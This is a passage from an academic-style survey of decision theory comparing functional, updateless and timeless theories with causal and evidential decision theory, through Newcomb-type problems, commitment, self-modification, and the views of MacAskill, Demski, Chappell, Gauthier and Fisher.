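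Levinstein and Soares try to show that this position has bad results, using a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death, who predicts people perfectly, has told the agent that he is coming for her tomorrow. He has already decided whether to wait in Damascus or Aleppo, and she will survive only if she is in the other city. She values her life at $1,000. For $1, she can buy a truly random coin, whose outcome Death cannot predict. If she flips it to pick her city, she has an even chance of living, but if she picks the city herself, she will certainly die. CDT nonetheless advises her not to buy the coin. It holds Death's location fixed while her choice varies, so whatever she believes about where he is, at least one city must offer an even chance of escape or better. CDT therefore values going to that city at $500 or more, and buying the coin at only $499.

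Turning down the coin is hard to defend, and the mistake seems to come from varying the act while holding fixed a prediction that is bound to match it. But EDT also recommends buying the coin, as Levinstein and Soares accept, so the case does not show that the agent chooses an output. The output argument, if sound, would show that the timeless theories rank an agent's real options and therefore compete with CDT and EDT. It assumes that she chooses both the act that her reasoning causes and whatever shares the output of that reasoning.

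### Binding and blindfolding

Other arguments start from what CDT and EDT themselves recommend. Suppose an agent learns that she will face the transparent Newcomb problem before the predictor has examined her. Whether she follows CDT or EDT, she will want to bind herself to leave the $1,000 behind. If the predictor is 99% accurate, she should be willing to pay up to about $979,000 to do so. An FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind without paying to bind herself and without needing advance warning. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to commit to something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had.

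In his 2010 report, Yudkowsky develops the point with a game devised by the philosopher Edward McClennen. Row moves first and Column second. Column always does better by playing a move called U, so Row expects U and protects himself, and each of them gets 2. If Row could rely on Column not to play U, Row would get 4 and Column 3. Column might pay for a device that prevents him from playing U and end up with, say, 2.8. McClennen argued that it is better to be resolute, that is, to keep to a plan without paying for a device. Yudkowsky thinks it is better still to need no resolve, because one would make the same decision at any time. He notes, however, that Row has to know what Column will do. If Column privately gives up U and Row protects himself anyway, Column gets only 1, his worst result.

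Causal theorists reply that a CDT agent who binds herself has not changed her mind, because she is judging two different acts. Committing early causes the predictor to fill the box, and leaving the $1,000 behind later does not. Yudkowsky answers with a case he calls Newcomb's Soda, in which an EDT agent could make the same excuse. Researchers give her one of two sodas at random. One produces an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the other for vanilla. She then picks one of the two flavours to eat. Everyone who drank the soda that produces the chocolate desire gets $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream gets $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who picked each flavour had drunk the matching soda.

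After drinking, an EDT agent picks chocolate, which she values at $900,000, over vanilla, which she values at $101,000. Before drinking, she would rather commit to vanilla, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get and earns her an extra $1,000. She could protest that the two decisions differ because only the later one is evidence about her soda. Few causal theorists would accept this, and Yudkowsky thinks they should give up their own excuse too. In his view, the time of a decision matters only if it affects the agent's outcome. But someone who thinks choices should depend on what they cause, not on what they are evidence for, has a principled reason to treat the two excuses differently. Yudkowsky grants that his criterion needs further defence, which he seeks in the argument about self-modification.

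The value-of-information argument targets EDT. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because if she couldn't see inside, she would take one box and probably find the million. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, because economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An FDT agent takes only box B whether or not she can see the money, so she has no use for a blindfold. A blindfold would not help a CDT agent either, because she would still take both boxes.

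The economists' principle, though, covers only cases where learning something changes nothing but what the agent knows. A bank clerk may be safer from robbers if she does not know the combination of the safe, and nobody would call her irrational for preferring not to learn it. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor responds to what the agent would do if she saw a full box, so an evidential theorist can say that paying for the blindfold is sensible.

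Both arguments show that agents who follow the standard theories would sometimes pay for something that an FDT agent does not need. To conclude that leaving the $1,000 behind is itself rational, one also has to assume that an act worth committing to is worth doing. Parfit denied this in his discussion of the stranded driver. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the two arguments get their "teeth" from the further claim that FDT agents end up with more utility.

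### Rewriting oneself

An agent who could edit her own decision-making would not need to make a separate commitment for each problem. Yudkowsky calls an agent "reflectively inconsistent" if she would prefer a different method of deciding. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's problem is one example. If she could edit her program before the predictor examined her, she would add an exception for that problem telling her to take only box B, just as she would commit to one-boxing in advance.

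To make the argument general, Yudkowsky invents two agents. Gloria works out how people fare if they make each possible decision, including any effects of others predicting it, and makes the one with the best result. Reena follows CDT but can make resolutions that she is certain to keep. She expects to meet problems with predictors but does not know which ones, so she cannot list exceptions in advance, and her best resolution is to act as Gloria would. Yudkowsky says that Reena "reflectively reduces to Gloria", and he designed TDT to agree with Gloria whenever the agent fully understands a problem of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an agent who follows the correct theory should endorse using it. CDT fails this test, and they believe that FDT passes it in fair problems.

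The argument does not quite lead a CDT agent to adopt TDT. Suppose that one predictor examines her at six in the morning, she rewrites herself at seven, and another predictor examines her at eight. At noon she faces both predictors' boxes. The rewrite can affect what the second predictor put in the box but not what the first one did. By the CDT standard she uses at seven, the best new program therefore takes one box from the second predictor and both boxes from the first. Similarly, it cooperates with copies of her made after seven and defects against a twin who already existed. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, under CDT, an agent should stop using CDT in future problems but keep using it in any that have already begun. Reena's resolution to imitate Gloria in every problem is therefore broader than CDT can justify. The theory that CDT recommends treats problems differently depending on whether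 they began before or after the agent adopted it, which is odd for an account of rationality and distinguishes it from TDT.

Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept the result and hold that this inconsistency over time is rational. Yudkowsky concedes that wanting to change one's method of deciding is not always a sign that the method is bad. For example, anyone who maximizes expected utility would rewrite herself to choose by alphabetical order if a mind-reading superintelligence would otherwise kill her daughter. He therefore sets aside problems that reward a method of deciding itself, as he and Soares later did in defending Newcomb's problem as a fair test. A causal theorist could insist on a stricter test, under which nothing may respond to a decision until the agent has acted on it. Yudkowsky agrees that a CDT agent who faced only problems that pass this test would have no reason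 to rewrite herself.

A theory can also endorse itself and still be hopeless. Yudkowsky remarks that someone who always picks the alphabetically first option will never abandon "alphabetical" decision theory, because no rival comes before it in the alphabet. So the self-modification argument at most counts against CDT. It shows that a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors would not keep her theory, which is a defect only if the true theory of rational choice has to recommend itself.

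### The best policy by the prior

FDT's supporters often say that it gets the most utility without saying from what point of view they are measuring. The philosopher William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) objected that this made the claim too vague to assess. Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on such theories, replied with a more exact standard, that an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to the prior, meaning the probabilities that hold before she has observed anything. He explained that FDT was an umbrella term, partly vague by design, and that UDT illustrates the standard more concretely. He mostly endorses the claim that FDT does better only where it recommends the same acts as UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that ranks policies, and wrote about single acts to keep their paper simple.

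Demski states the standard for one-player games, which can be represented as trees. The tree starts from a single point and branches at each move, by chance or by the player, until it reaches the payoffs. Points that the player cannot tell apart belong to the same information state, and her policy must give the same move at each of them. A policy's expected utility is the sum of the payoffs at the end of each path, each multiplied by the probability of reaching it from the start.

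The transparent Newcomb problem can be drawn as such a tree if the prediction is one of the moves. First the predictor imagines the agent in front of a full box. The imagined agent has the same information as a real agent facing a full box, so the policy gives both the same move. The predictor misreads that move 1% of the time. She then fills the box or leaves it empty, and the agent sees it and chooses for real, following one of four possible policies.

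| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take box B only | Take box B only | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take box B only | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Game theorists often require a plan to be best from each later point onwards as well as from the start. That would rule this policy out, since an agent who sees that box B is full gains $1,000 by taking both. Demski says that CDT in effect imposes this extra requirement and UDT drops it. For games of this kind, his account has the advantage of needing no suppositions about impossible mathematics, because the player compares policies that are all possible ways to play.

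MacAskill had seen Demski's standard in a comment on a draft and objected that it leads to absurd choices. Suppose he is choosing between an avocado and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. Avocado has the higher expected utility under his prior, but he should obviously choose hummus.

Demski answered that the standard applies to policies, and a policy can depend on what the agent has learned. Suppose MacAskill's prior probability of preferring avocado was 0.7, and the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other 4. "Always take avocado" then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. "Taste both and take the one you like" has an expected utility of 10. Under the best policy as judged by the prior, he therefore chooses hummus once he has found that he prefers it. This seems to answer the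 objection completely.

In the sandwich case, as with Dai's urn, following the best policy gives the same result as updating on the evidence. The shop's stock does not depend on a prediction of what MacAskill would choose after tasting both sandwiches, so how he would respond to one discovery does not affect what happens if he makes the other. Demski points out that the two approaches do not always give the same result. In the transparent Newcomb problem, what the agent would do on seeing a full box helps determine whether she sees one.

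The standard requires a prior, but descriptions of decision problems often begin after the agent has already seen something. In MacAskill's main example, the agent can already see a bomb in one of the boxes. Demski therefore proposes that anyone stating a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of getting agents into it. He calls this the "construction", and he would judge agents by how well they deal with the construction as a whole. Suppose someone finds two open boxes in the street, one holding $1,000 and the other $1,000,000, and no predictor was involved. For CDT and EDT, this is the same choice an agent faces when she sees two full boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. By Demski's standard it is a different problem, and the person in the street should take both boxes because what she would do had no influence on what was in them.

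Some decision problems cannot be set up for certain kinds of agent. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing them full can never face two full boxes, because the predictor would have left one empty. Demski thinks this can count in a theory's favour, since following the theory may make a bad situation impossible.

If one accepts his standard, UDT is the best theory for one-player games almost by definition, and its advice about them is clear. Demski adds that the standard also has support from outside UDT. Agents who follow CDT or EDT would often choose FDT over their own theories for later problems, while agents who follow FDT would keep it. For CDT, this support has the same limit as the self-modification argument, because it does not extend to predictions that have already been made.

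Demski does not claim to cover games with several players or agents who are uncertain about mathematics. The second gap matters because Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT with such agents in mind. It is also unclear which prior should count, since Demski refers both to the agent's own prior and to the prior that defines the problem. These are the same in a well-described puzzle, but a real person has held many different beliefs in her life and may have no idea how she came to be in her situation.

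The standard also assumes that an agent who now knows more should still follow the policy that looked best at the start. One defender, who had edited Levinstein and Soares's paper, admitted in the same discussion that considering everything, rather than only what lies downstream of a choice, needs justification, and that the case for it could have been more compelling.

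## The objection that it answers a different question

An agent facing a full box might accept everything in Demski's account of the best policy and still ask why she should follow it now. Some critics think timeless theorists cannot answer her because their theories address a different question. On this view, CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are rational, while the timeless theories describe the kind of agent it is advantageous to be. MacAskill argued for this in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using distinctions common in moral philosophy.

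### MacAskill's argument

An evaluative focal point is a kind of thing that a theory is used to judge. Most moral philosophers and decision theorists judge acts, but one can also judge characters, motives, dispositions, beliefs and sets of rules. Act utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, have acts as their only focal point. Global utilitarians apply the same test to everything, so they also judge motives and rules.

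A theory can evaluate something directly or indirectly. MacAskill's example is the rule-consequentialism of the philosopher Brad Hooker, who judges sets of rules directly, by their consequences, and acts indirectly, by whether they conform to the best set. If the best set includes a rule against lying, telling the truth may be right even when a lie would do more good.

MacAskill also separates a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. In chess, a player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better with rules of thumb, such as not bringing out her queen too early. Likewise, a person who has never heard of utilitarianism could act rightly by its criterion in every decision. Learning that it is true might even make her act worse by that criterion, for example if her friends began to feel that she was using them.

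MacAskill could not tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper whether FDT is meant to assess acts, agents, characters, decision procedures or the outputs of procedures. He found that they mean several different things when they write that FDT does better than its rivals. Sometimes they mean the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes the expected result, without saying when the expectation is formed. Most often, they compare how agents would fare over their lives if they followed each theory. They ask, for example, which theory a parent would want a beloved daughter to follow, and whether the parent should hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopts a "correct" theory and does worse.

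MacAskill reads FDT as an attempt to find the best decision procedure. On that reading, an act is rational if it conforms to the best procedure, so FDT assesses acts indirectly, while CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness that assess acts directly. He concludes that FDT is "not playing the same game as CDT or EDT", and finds it odd that a whole paper compares them as rivals.

MacAskill also doubts that FDT is the best procedure, because which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, a parent would hope that her daughter followed a different procedure. A human brain also couldn't carry out the calculations of FDT, CDT or EDT at every moment. He thinks the best procedure for a person is a collection of rough rules, and he is glad that he doesn't run any of the three theories.

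Schwarz makes a similar point about machines in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime could give a CDT agent different desires instead of building in FDT. The agent could be proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer, or it could care about other people. Suppose a prisoner values her twin's money as much as her own. Cooperating instead of defecting raises their combined payoff from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 if the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 if the twin defects, so under CDT she should cooperate. Schwarz admits that such an agent would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but he thinks situations like Newcomb's problem almost never arise.

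MacAskill's conclusion that FDT is not a rival to CDT does not follow from FDT's being indirect. Hooker's theory is indirect about acts, yet it is a rival to act utilitarianism, because followers of the two theories disagree about whether a particular lie is right. If FDT is indirect in the same way, it competes with CDT over which acts are rational. It avoids that competition only if it offers a procedure and implies nothing about the rationality of acts. Yet elsewhere in his essay MacAskill treats FDT as a theory of acts, objecting that it would have someone knowingly take a box with a live bomb in it. Critics can fairly make both complaints, but the two are best read as a dilemma because they rely on different readings of the theory. Either FDT is a theory of rational acts and gives absurd advice, or it is a theory of good procedures and does not compete with CDT.

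### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill thinks writers on LessWrong are right to ask what sort of agent to be, a question academic decision theorists seldom discuss. He would answer it by applying ordinary expected utility theory to every focal point, so that the right x, whatever x may be, is the one that maximizes expected utility. He favours the causal version, which he calls global CDT.

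MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting is the right act unless the other prisoner would put the money to good use. But the right sort of person to be is still a cooperator if she faces many such dilemmas, if people offer chances to cooperate only to past cooperators, or if others can see what she is like. MacAskill would say much the same about blackmail and the stranded hitchhiker. He avoids Parfit's phrase "rational irrationality" because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational, whereas he thinks a rational disposition leads to an irrational act.

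MacAskill does not discuss the twin version, and none of his conditions holds there, because the prisoners play once, in separate rooms, with nobody watching. Global CDT's verdict on character then depends on when the twin was created, as it does for a CDT agent who rewrites herself. If the twin already exists, the agent should both defect and be a defector. If a scientist will create the twin by copying her tomorrow, she should become a cooperator today, even though defecting will still be the right act once she is in the room.

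A cooperative character can also be worth having for its outside benefits. If it would earn her $5,000 over her life through other people's trust, that outweighs the $1,000 it costs her against an existing twin.

Global CDT therefore differs from FDT in substance. An FDT agent cooperates with a twin who already exists. Global CDT does not support that act, and it supports the character that leads to it only if that character brings some outside benefit. Someone who says that FDT is really a good theory of character has to say what makes a character good, and if the answer is its causal effects, FDT is sometimes wrong about character too.

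### Desirable dispositions and rational acts

Chappell had already separated character from action in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*. He begins with cases in which irrationality clearly benefits the agent, such as one where a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who reasons above some minimum standard. He concludes that we cannot discover what is rational by finding out which agents end up rich, the method Yudkowsky had suggested. A reader replied, as timeless theorists usually do, that the demon responds to how people reason and not to what they would do.

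That reply does not work for Chappell's main example, adapted from Parfit. Tom is visibly disposed to carry out his threats, whatever the consequences for himself. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him, just as visibly, ignore all threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off. In this case Tom was responding only to what Joe would do.

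Suppose that shining the shoes is as bad for Joe as losing $10, and being blown up is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Without the pill, Tom would threaten him every day. With it, Tom threatens him by mistake on one day in a million. Giving in would cost Joe $10 a day, whereas ignoring threats costs an average of $1 a day, so he is right to take the pill. But on the day of the glitch, ignoring the threat costs him $1,000,000, and shining the shoes would cost only $10. Chappell thinks that ignoring it is disastrously foolish, even though the disposition was a good one to acquire.

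Another reader used game theory to object that Joe wants Tom to *believe* that Joe ignores threats. Once Tom believes this, he changes his plans, and Joe's strategy is no longer irrational. This seems right as long as Tom stays away, but it does not help Joe when Tom comes back.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that decision theories are about which decisions are wise and sensible, not about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. In one example, a predictor who is right 99.9% of the time puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those who he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. It is very useful to be the sort of person who would cut off the leg, because such people nearly always wake up. But once someone has been awake for thirty years, cutting off her leg cannot make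 it more likely that she woke, and the blogger thinks it would be crazy for her to do it.

The essay treats blackmail in the same way. If a reliable predictor blackmails only people who would pay him $100, it is better to be someone who would refuse. But once he has made his threat, it is rational to pay the $100 rather than have one's life ruined. Followers of FDT reject this separation between beneficial and rational dispositions, and the blogger says they need to give an argument for rejecting it.

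One reader on LessWrong replied that anyone is free to win by definition, but that the rest of the essay then has no purpose. The reply is fair as far as the definition goes. Even if philosophers all agreed to call FDT a theory of programming, the rescued hitchhiker would still have to decide whether to pay. The request for an argument is more serious. The hitchhiker is asking about an act, and a theorist who answers with facts about policies or algorithms needs to explain why those facts bear on it. The arguments from binding and self-modification are attempts to explain this.

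### Attempts at reconciliation

Several writers on LessWrong and elsewhere have tried to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that they are answering different questions. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, regards the choice between causal and evidential reasoning as a real disagreement, with reasonable people on both sides. But he thinks the dispute about updating is largely about what the project of decision theory is and what words like "right" mean.

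People who build AI systems want to know how a machine should make decisions. Christiano expects that philosophers would mostly agree with them if they considered that question, since even causal theorists would see that building an AI to follow CDT has bad consequences. He thinks most causal theorists would also agree that they should become people who fare better if they could, even if that meant no longer doing what they call the right thing. The two groups would still differ over which questions are interesting and how to use the word "right", but communities that seldom need to talk to each other can live with that difference.

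Christiano thinks some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. At the cash machine, he allows that he might exist only in the mind of someone predicting what he would do. If so, his decision to pay may help cause the rescue, which gives even a causal theorist a reason to pay.

This diagnosis suits UDT better than TDT. Christiano describes Yudkowsky as a causal theorist who has given up updating. But a causal theorist who merely stopped updating would still defect against a twin who already exists, and Yudkowsky would cooperate. A TDT agent does update, so updating doesn't explain why she disagrees with CDT about the twin or about Newcomb's original problem, where she can't see what the predictor put in the boxes. The agreement about what to build is also narrower than Christiano suggests. As with the CDT agent who rewrites herself, a causal theorist would want the machine to take both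 boxes from any predictor whose prediction was already fixed when its builders chose the design.

In *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Cole Wyeth, an AI researcher at the University of Waterloo, distinguishes three kinds of theory. Action theory is about the best act for a decision-maker treated as separate from the rest of the world. It grew out of work on gambling and economics, and Wyeth puts CDT here. Policy theory is about the best policy when details of the policy may affect the world other than through the agent's acts, as they do when a predictor simulates her. Agent theory is about the best agent to build when the agent is a physical part of the world. In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful*, Wyeth calls FDT "explicitly a policy theory" and is fairly convinced that it is correct within its domain. He suspects that the domain is small, because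 FDT does better than CDT mainly for agents that are simple programs with exact copies.

Wyeth describes the three theories as a ladder of simplifications, not as answers to unrelated questions. Action theory is the simplest, and he holds that agent theory should ultimately settle disputes among the others. If CDT is a simplification that ignores leaks, it is least reliable when a predictor has studied the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem. A follower of FDT could accept this description, but most causal theorists would not, because they think CDT gives the right answer there. Wyeth himself would take one box, but only because he might be inside the predictor's simulation. If he knew he was not, he would take both.

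In July 2026 another contributor to LessWrong proposed conceding the critics' point and renaming the subject "commitment theory". Everyone agrees that someone who expects a predictor to blackmail her should commit in advance to refusing, if she can. The proposal generalizes this into one "great commitment", made as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. Commitment theory would study how people should force their future selves to be irrational, leaving decision theory to study which choices are rational. The mathematics of UDT and FDT would be an attempt to specify what the great commitment covers. The contributor expects commitment theory to give the same advice as FDT without claiming that it is rational to take the box with the bomb.

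Causal theorists have little reason to object to a person binding herself to one-boxing before the prediction. Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that she should do so if she can. In his view, her later self then makes no decision but carries out the earlier plan like an automaton, so a theory of rational decisions would have nothing to criticize.

Commitment theory matches FDT only for people who made the commitment in time. If the rescued hitchhiker had never heard of these theories and had made no commitment before her rescue, FDT would still tell her to pay. A commitment she makes at the cash machine cannot have helped to save her, so by the causal reasoning that is supposed to justify commitments, she should pay only if being committed will help her later. The proposal's author replies that nobody has been predicting uncommitted people's behaviour accurately enough for this to matter.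 That is plausible for real people, but Parfit's hitchhiker has just met someone who can predict her that accurately. The author does not ultimately prefer this framing, and offers it mainly to make FDT's advice easier for sceptics to accept.

### Demski's case that the theories conflict

Demski argues against this kind of reconciliation. He is responding to the view that the theories give different answers because they address different questions, with UDT identifying the best policy and CDT and EDT identifying the best act.

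His first argument concerns what a decision problem is. An adviser begins with what Demski calls a "decision-point", which consists of a person's beliefs and desires at a certain moment and the acts open to her. A designer begins earlier, by asking what will happen if she puts a given decision procedure into a situation. For her, a decision problem is a function that takes a procedure and returns an outcome. His game tree for the transparent Newcomb problem can be read as such a function.

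Demski thinks the designer can see whether someone who follows the advice could be in the situation described, while the adviser misses this. In the smoking lesion problem, if everyone followed CDT, everyone would smoke, with or without the lesion. The statistics in the story would then be false, or at least would not apply to people who follow CDT. A CDT agent who believed them would be mistaken about herself, and it seems unfair to judge a theory by what its followers do when misinformed. Demski therefore compares procedures by their average results in problems where the agents' beliefs are accurate. By that standard, leaving the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem is better, whichever question one began with.

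A causal theorist can accept the point about accurate beliefs but reject average results as the standard. Average results measure how well a procedure does across a whole problem, and the critics deny that this determines which act is rational at one point in it. Demski also concedes that a UDT agent, unlike a CDT or EDT agent, needs a prior, which the decision problem does not supply. He considers a stricter requirement that even an agent whom the predictor only imagines must have accurate beliefs, including about whether she might be imaginary. That requirement is more favorable to theories on which agents update, and he is not sure that it is any less general.

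Demski's second argument is about what makes something a single agent. A shark's skin helps it glide through water and its heart pumps blood, but both serve common purposes. A person's decisions over time should fit together in the same way, so good advice should not make her decisions work against each other. One test he suggests is whether some other way of deciding would be better from the point of view of every decision she makes.

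CDT can fail this test. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the boxes are transparent, and a CDT agent pays $100,000 before the prediction to bind herself to taking only box B. She ends up with $900,000. If she could be relied on to leave the $1,000 behind without being bound, she would have $1,000,000. She would prefer that result to the $900,000 both when she pays for the binding and when she is standing in front of the boxes.

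However, the test does not always favour the timeless theories. In the counterfactual mugging, an agent who has seen tails and cares only about what actually happens loses $100 by paying, so paying is not better from every point of view. Demski accepts this and allows that she may reasonably want money only in the real world. He hopes for a general account in which agents may or may not update, depending on what they care about.

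A LessWrong essay, *You're Not One "You"*, questions whether a person is a single agent in the sense Demski needs. It describes a smaller version of the mugging, in which someone wins $2 on heads if a predictor expects her to pay $1 on tails. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50. The essay then divides the roles among three people. Alice accepts the bet, Bob collects the $2 on heads, and Clare has to pay the $1 on tails. Alice cares equally about Bob and Clare, who each care only about themselves. Alice and Bob want Clare to pay, but it is not irrational for her to refuse.

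According to the essay, one person before the toss, after heads and after tails is like these three people, except that the three stages are more alike. The theories answer different questions because EDT serves the person who has seen tails, and FDT serves the person who has not yet seen the coin. The essay finds no way to choose between them without assuming the answer. Even so, it identifies a point on which they disagree, which is whose expected utility the person asked for the dollar should maximize once the coin has landed tails.

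### Opposite advice at one moment

Even when CDT and FDT recommend different acts to one agent at one moment, they may not be rivals. That depends on whether supporters of each theory claim to know what the agent should do, all things considered. Similarly, if one person tells a driver that the quickest road goes left and another tells her that the prettiest road goes right, they disagree only if each is also telling her which road to take.

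Levinstein and Soares offer FDT as a replacement for EDT and CDT, which they call "the leading contenders as theories of rational action". Their opponents also treat it as a rival to those theories. Schwarz says that a follower of FDT asks a different question about her options, but he thinks the answers are incompatible. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks she would be insane not to pay, while Yudkowsky and Soares think she would be irrational to pay. He adds that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

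*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* helps to explain how theories that address different questions can still conflict. The "if" in the expected utility formula can be read in three ways, and people who agree about every cause and correlation in a case can still get different answers depending on which reading they use. EDT, CDT and FDT disagree about which reading matters for the question they share, which is what the agent should do. Philosophers already treat EDT and CDT as rivals on this basis, so FDT's use of a different reading is not enough to rule it out as a decision theory.

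FDT does differ from CDT and EDT in one respect, the situations an agent uses to evaluate an act. An agent who follows CDT or EDT evaluates refusing to pay a blackmailer by considering situations in which she refuses. Suppose that an FDT agent faces a blackmailer who predicts people with 99% accuracy and threatens only those he thinks will pay. When she supposes that her decision function returns "refuse", she gives 99% of the weight to situations in which he never threatens her, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz points out that this cannot be a claim about what would happen if she refused, because she doesn't refuse in those situations. He thinks it also undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's appeal to Joyce's theorem, which requires that an agent does the act in the situations she uses to evaluate it.

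MacAskill, too, remarks that strictly speaking FDT assesses the outputs of algorithms rather than acts in CDT's sense, though he doubts that this affects his other objections. The critics are therefore right that "refuse" means something closer to a policy in FDT's calculation than in CDT's. But Yudkowsky and Soares use FDT's calculation to advise someone who has already received the threat, and a causal theorist gives her the opposite advice.

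Timeless theorists could avoid the conflict by withdrawing the advice and claiming only to rank policies or programs, but causal theorists can rank those too. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a policy-based form of CDT as a decision procedure for AI systems. Before the predictor examines the agent, the two sides will largely agree about which policy she should adopt for blackmail, the hitchhiker or the transparent boxes. They disagree about whether it is rational to carry out the policy later, and the idea that they are answering different questions is most plausible here. That idea does not explain the dispute over a twin who already exists. Adopting a policy of defecting would cause the agent to get $1,000 more than adopting a policy of cooperating, but FDT supports cooperating, so the two sides disagree about the policy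 as well as the act.

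## Earlier theories of rational dispositions and plans

Philosophers were arguing about whether a good disposition can make an act rational decades before Yudkowsky proposed TDT. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell called his target "the Eliezer-Gauthier methodology", after Yudkowsky and David Gauthier, whom Parfit had opposed on the same question. Gauthier and several other philosophers proposed rules under which the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case pays the stranger once he is safe in the city. His reasons for paying differ from rule to rule, and some apply only if he made a promise.

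### Constrained maximization and resolute choice

Gauthier wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral. In a 1986 book, he compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does his part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, even if he could gain by cheating, as long as he expects the others to do theirs. People who can tell the difference will leave the straightforward maximizer out of arrangements that rely on trust. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, who forgoes the gains from cheating but has more opportunities to cooperate. He also held that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too.

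On this view, the driver should be a constrained maximizer, and paying the stranger is rational because a constrained maximizer would pay. Gauthier did not assume that people can read each other perfectly. If the sums are as before and the stranger judges correctly with probability a whether the driver will pay, a driver who would pay can expect to lose a × $1,000 + (1 − a) × $1,000,000. A driver who would not pay can expect to lose a × $1,000,000. The disposition to pay is therefore better if a exceeds about 0.50025, so the stranger's judgment needs to be only slightly better than chance.

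Gauthier applied the same reasoning to nuclear deterrence, and critics objected that the best disposition can change over time. A leader may do best to be disposed to retaliate before an attack, because this discourages the enemy, but after an attack retaliation achieves nothing, and the leader would do better to be disposed against it. Similarly, the driver does best in the desert to be someone who pays, but at the cash machine he would do better to be someone who doesn't. A theory that derives rational acts from the best disposition therefore has to specify the time at which the disposition should be best.

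In 1994 Gauthier revised his view, holding that it is rational to carry out a plan only if the agent can expect to do better by carrying it out than she would have done had she never adopted it. The driver should still pay, because he is better off alive and $1,000 poorer than stranded in the desert. But a leader whose threat has failed should not retaliate, since she would end up worse off than if she had never made the threat. FDT does not distinguish between promises and threats in this way. If a reputation for retaliating makes attacks rare enough that the agent does better overall, an FDT agent retaliates even after the threat has failed to prevent an attack.

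McClennen approached the problem through plans that an agent expects she will later want to abandon. A "sophisticated" chooser predicts what she will do at each later stage and considers only plans that she will follow. A sophisticated driver predicts that he would keep his money, so he cannot sincerely promise to pay and is left in the desert. A "resolute" chooser adopts the plan that is best at the start, and later does what it requires because she adopted it. A resolute driver decides in the desert to pay, and the stranger sees that he means it and takes him to the city, where he pays.

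Resolute choice is a theory about acts, since it implies that handing over the money is rational. But it gives the driver a reason to pay only if he had planned to. Suppose the stranger had found him unconscious, concluded from the letters in his pocket that he was the sort of man who would pay, and driven him home. The driver would then have no plan to carry out. An FDT agent in his position would still pay, because the stranger's judgment depended on what the agent would do, even if the agent had never thought about it.

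### Fisher's critical point

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, the philosopher Justin Fisher tries to repair Gauthier's theory and addresses the question of timing. He says every choice has a critical point, which is the most recent time before the choice when the agent would naturally have had an opportunity to shape her dispositions. The rational act is the one that would follow from the disposition it would have been best to have at that point. In the hitchhiker case, the critical point comes before the driver meets the stranger, perhaps while the driver is growing up and learning to keep his word. A disposition to pay, acquired then, would help cause his rescue, so he should pay. If the critical point came after he reached the city, he should keep his money.

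The verdict therefore depends on where the critical point is, and some of Yudkowsky's readers complained that Fisher gives only informal guidance about this. Their example was a predictor who fills Newcomb's boxes after studying the state of the universe long before the agent is born. Nothing that shaped her dispositions during her life could have affected the prediction, so it seems she should take both boxes on Fisher's theory, whereas a TDT agent would take one. A defender of Fisher replied that he requires the critical point to come before the predictor settles the contents of the boxes. It could therefore be placed before her birth, or even at the beginning of time, if one is willing to say that the early universe was disposed to produce a one-boxer. This gives the answer that one-boxers want, but it places the critical point at a time when no one had a natural opportunity to shape her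 character.

Yudkowsky also objected that the best disposition has to be best by some standard, so Fisher already needs a theory of choice to rank dispositions. One could also ask which disposition for choosing dispositions is best. A TDT agent doesn't need to choose a disposition first, because she chooses well when she applies her theory directly to the decision.

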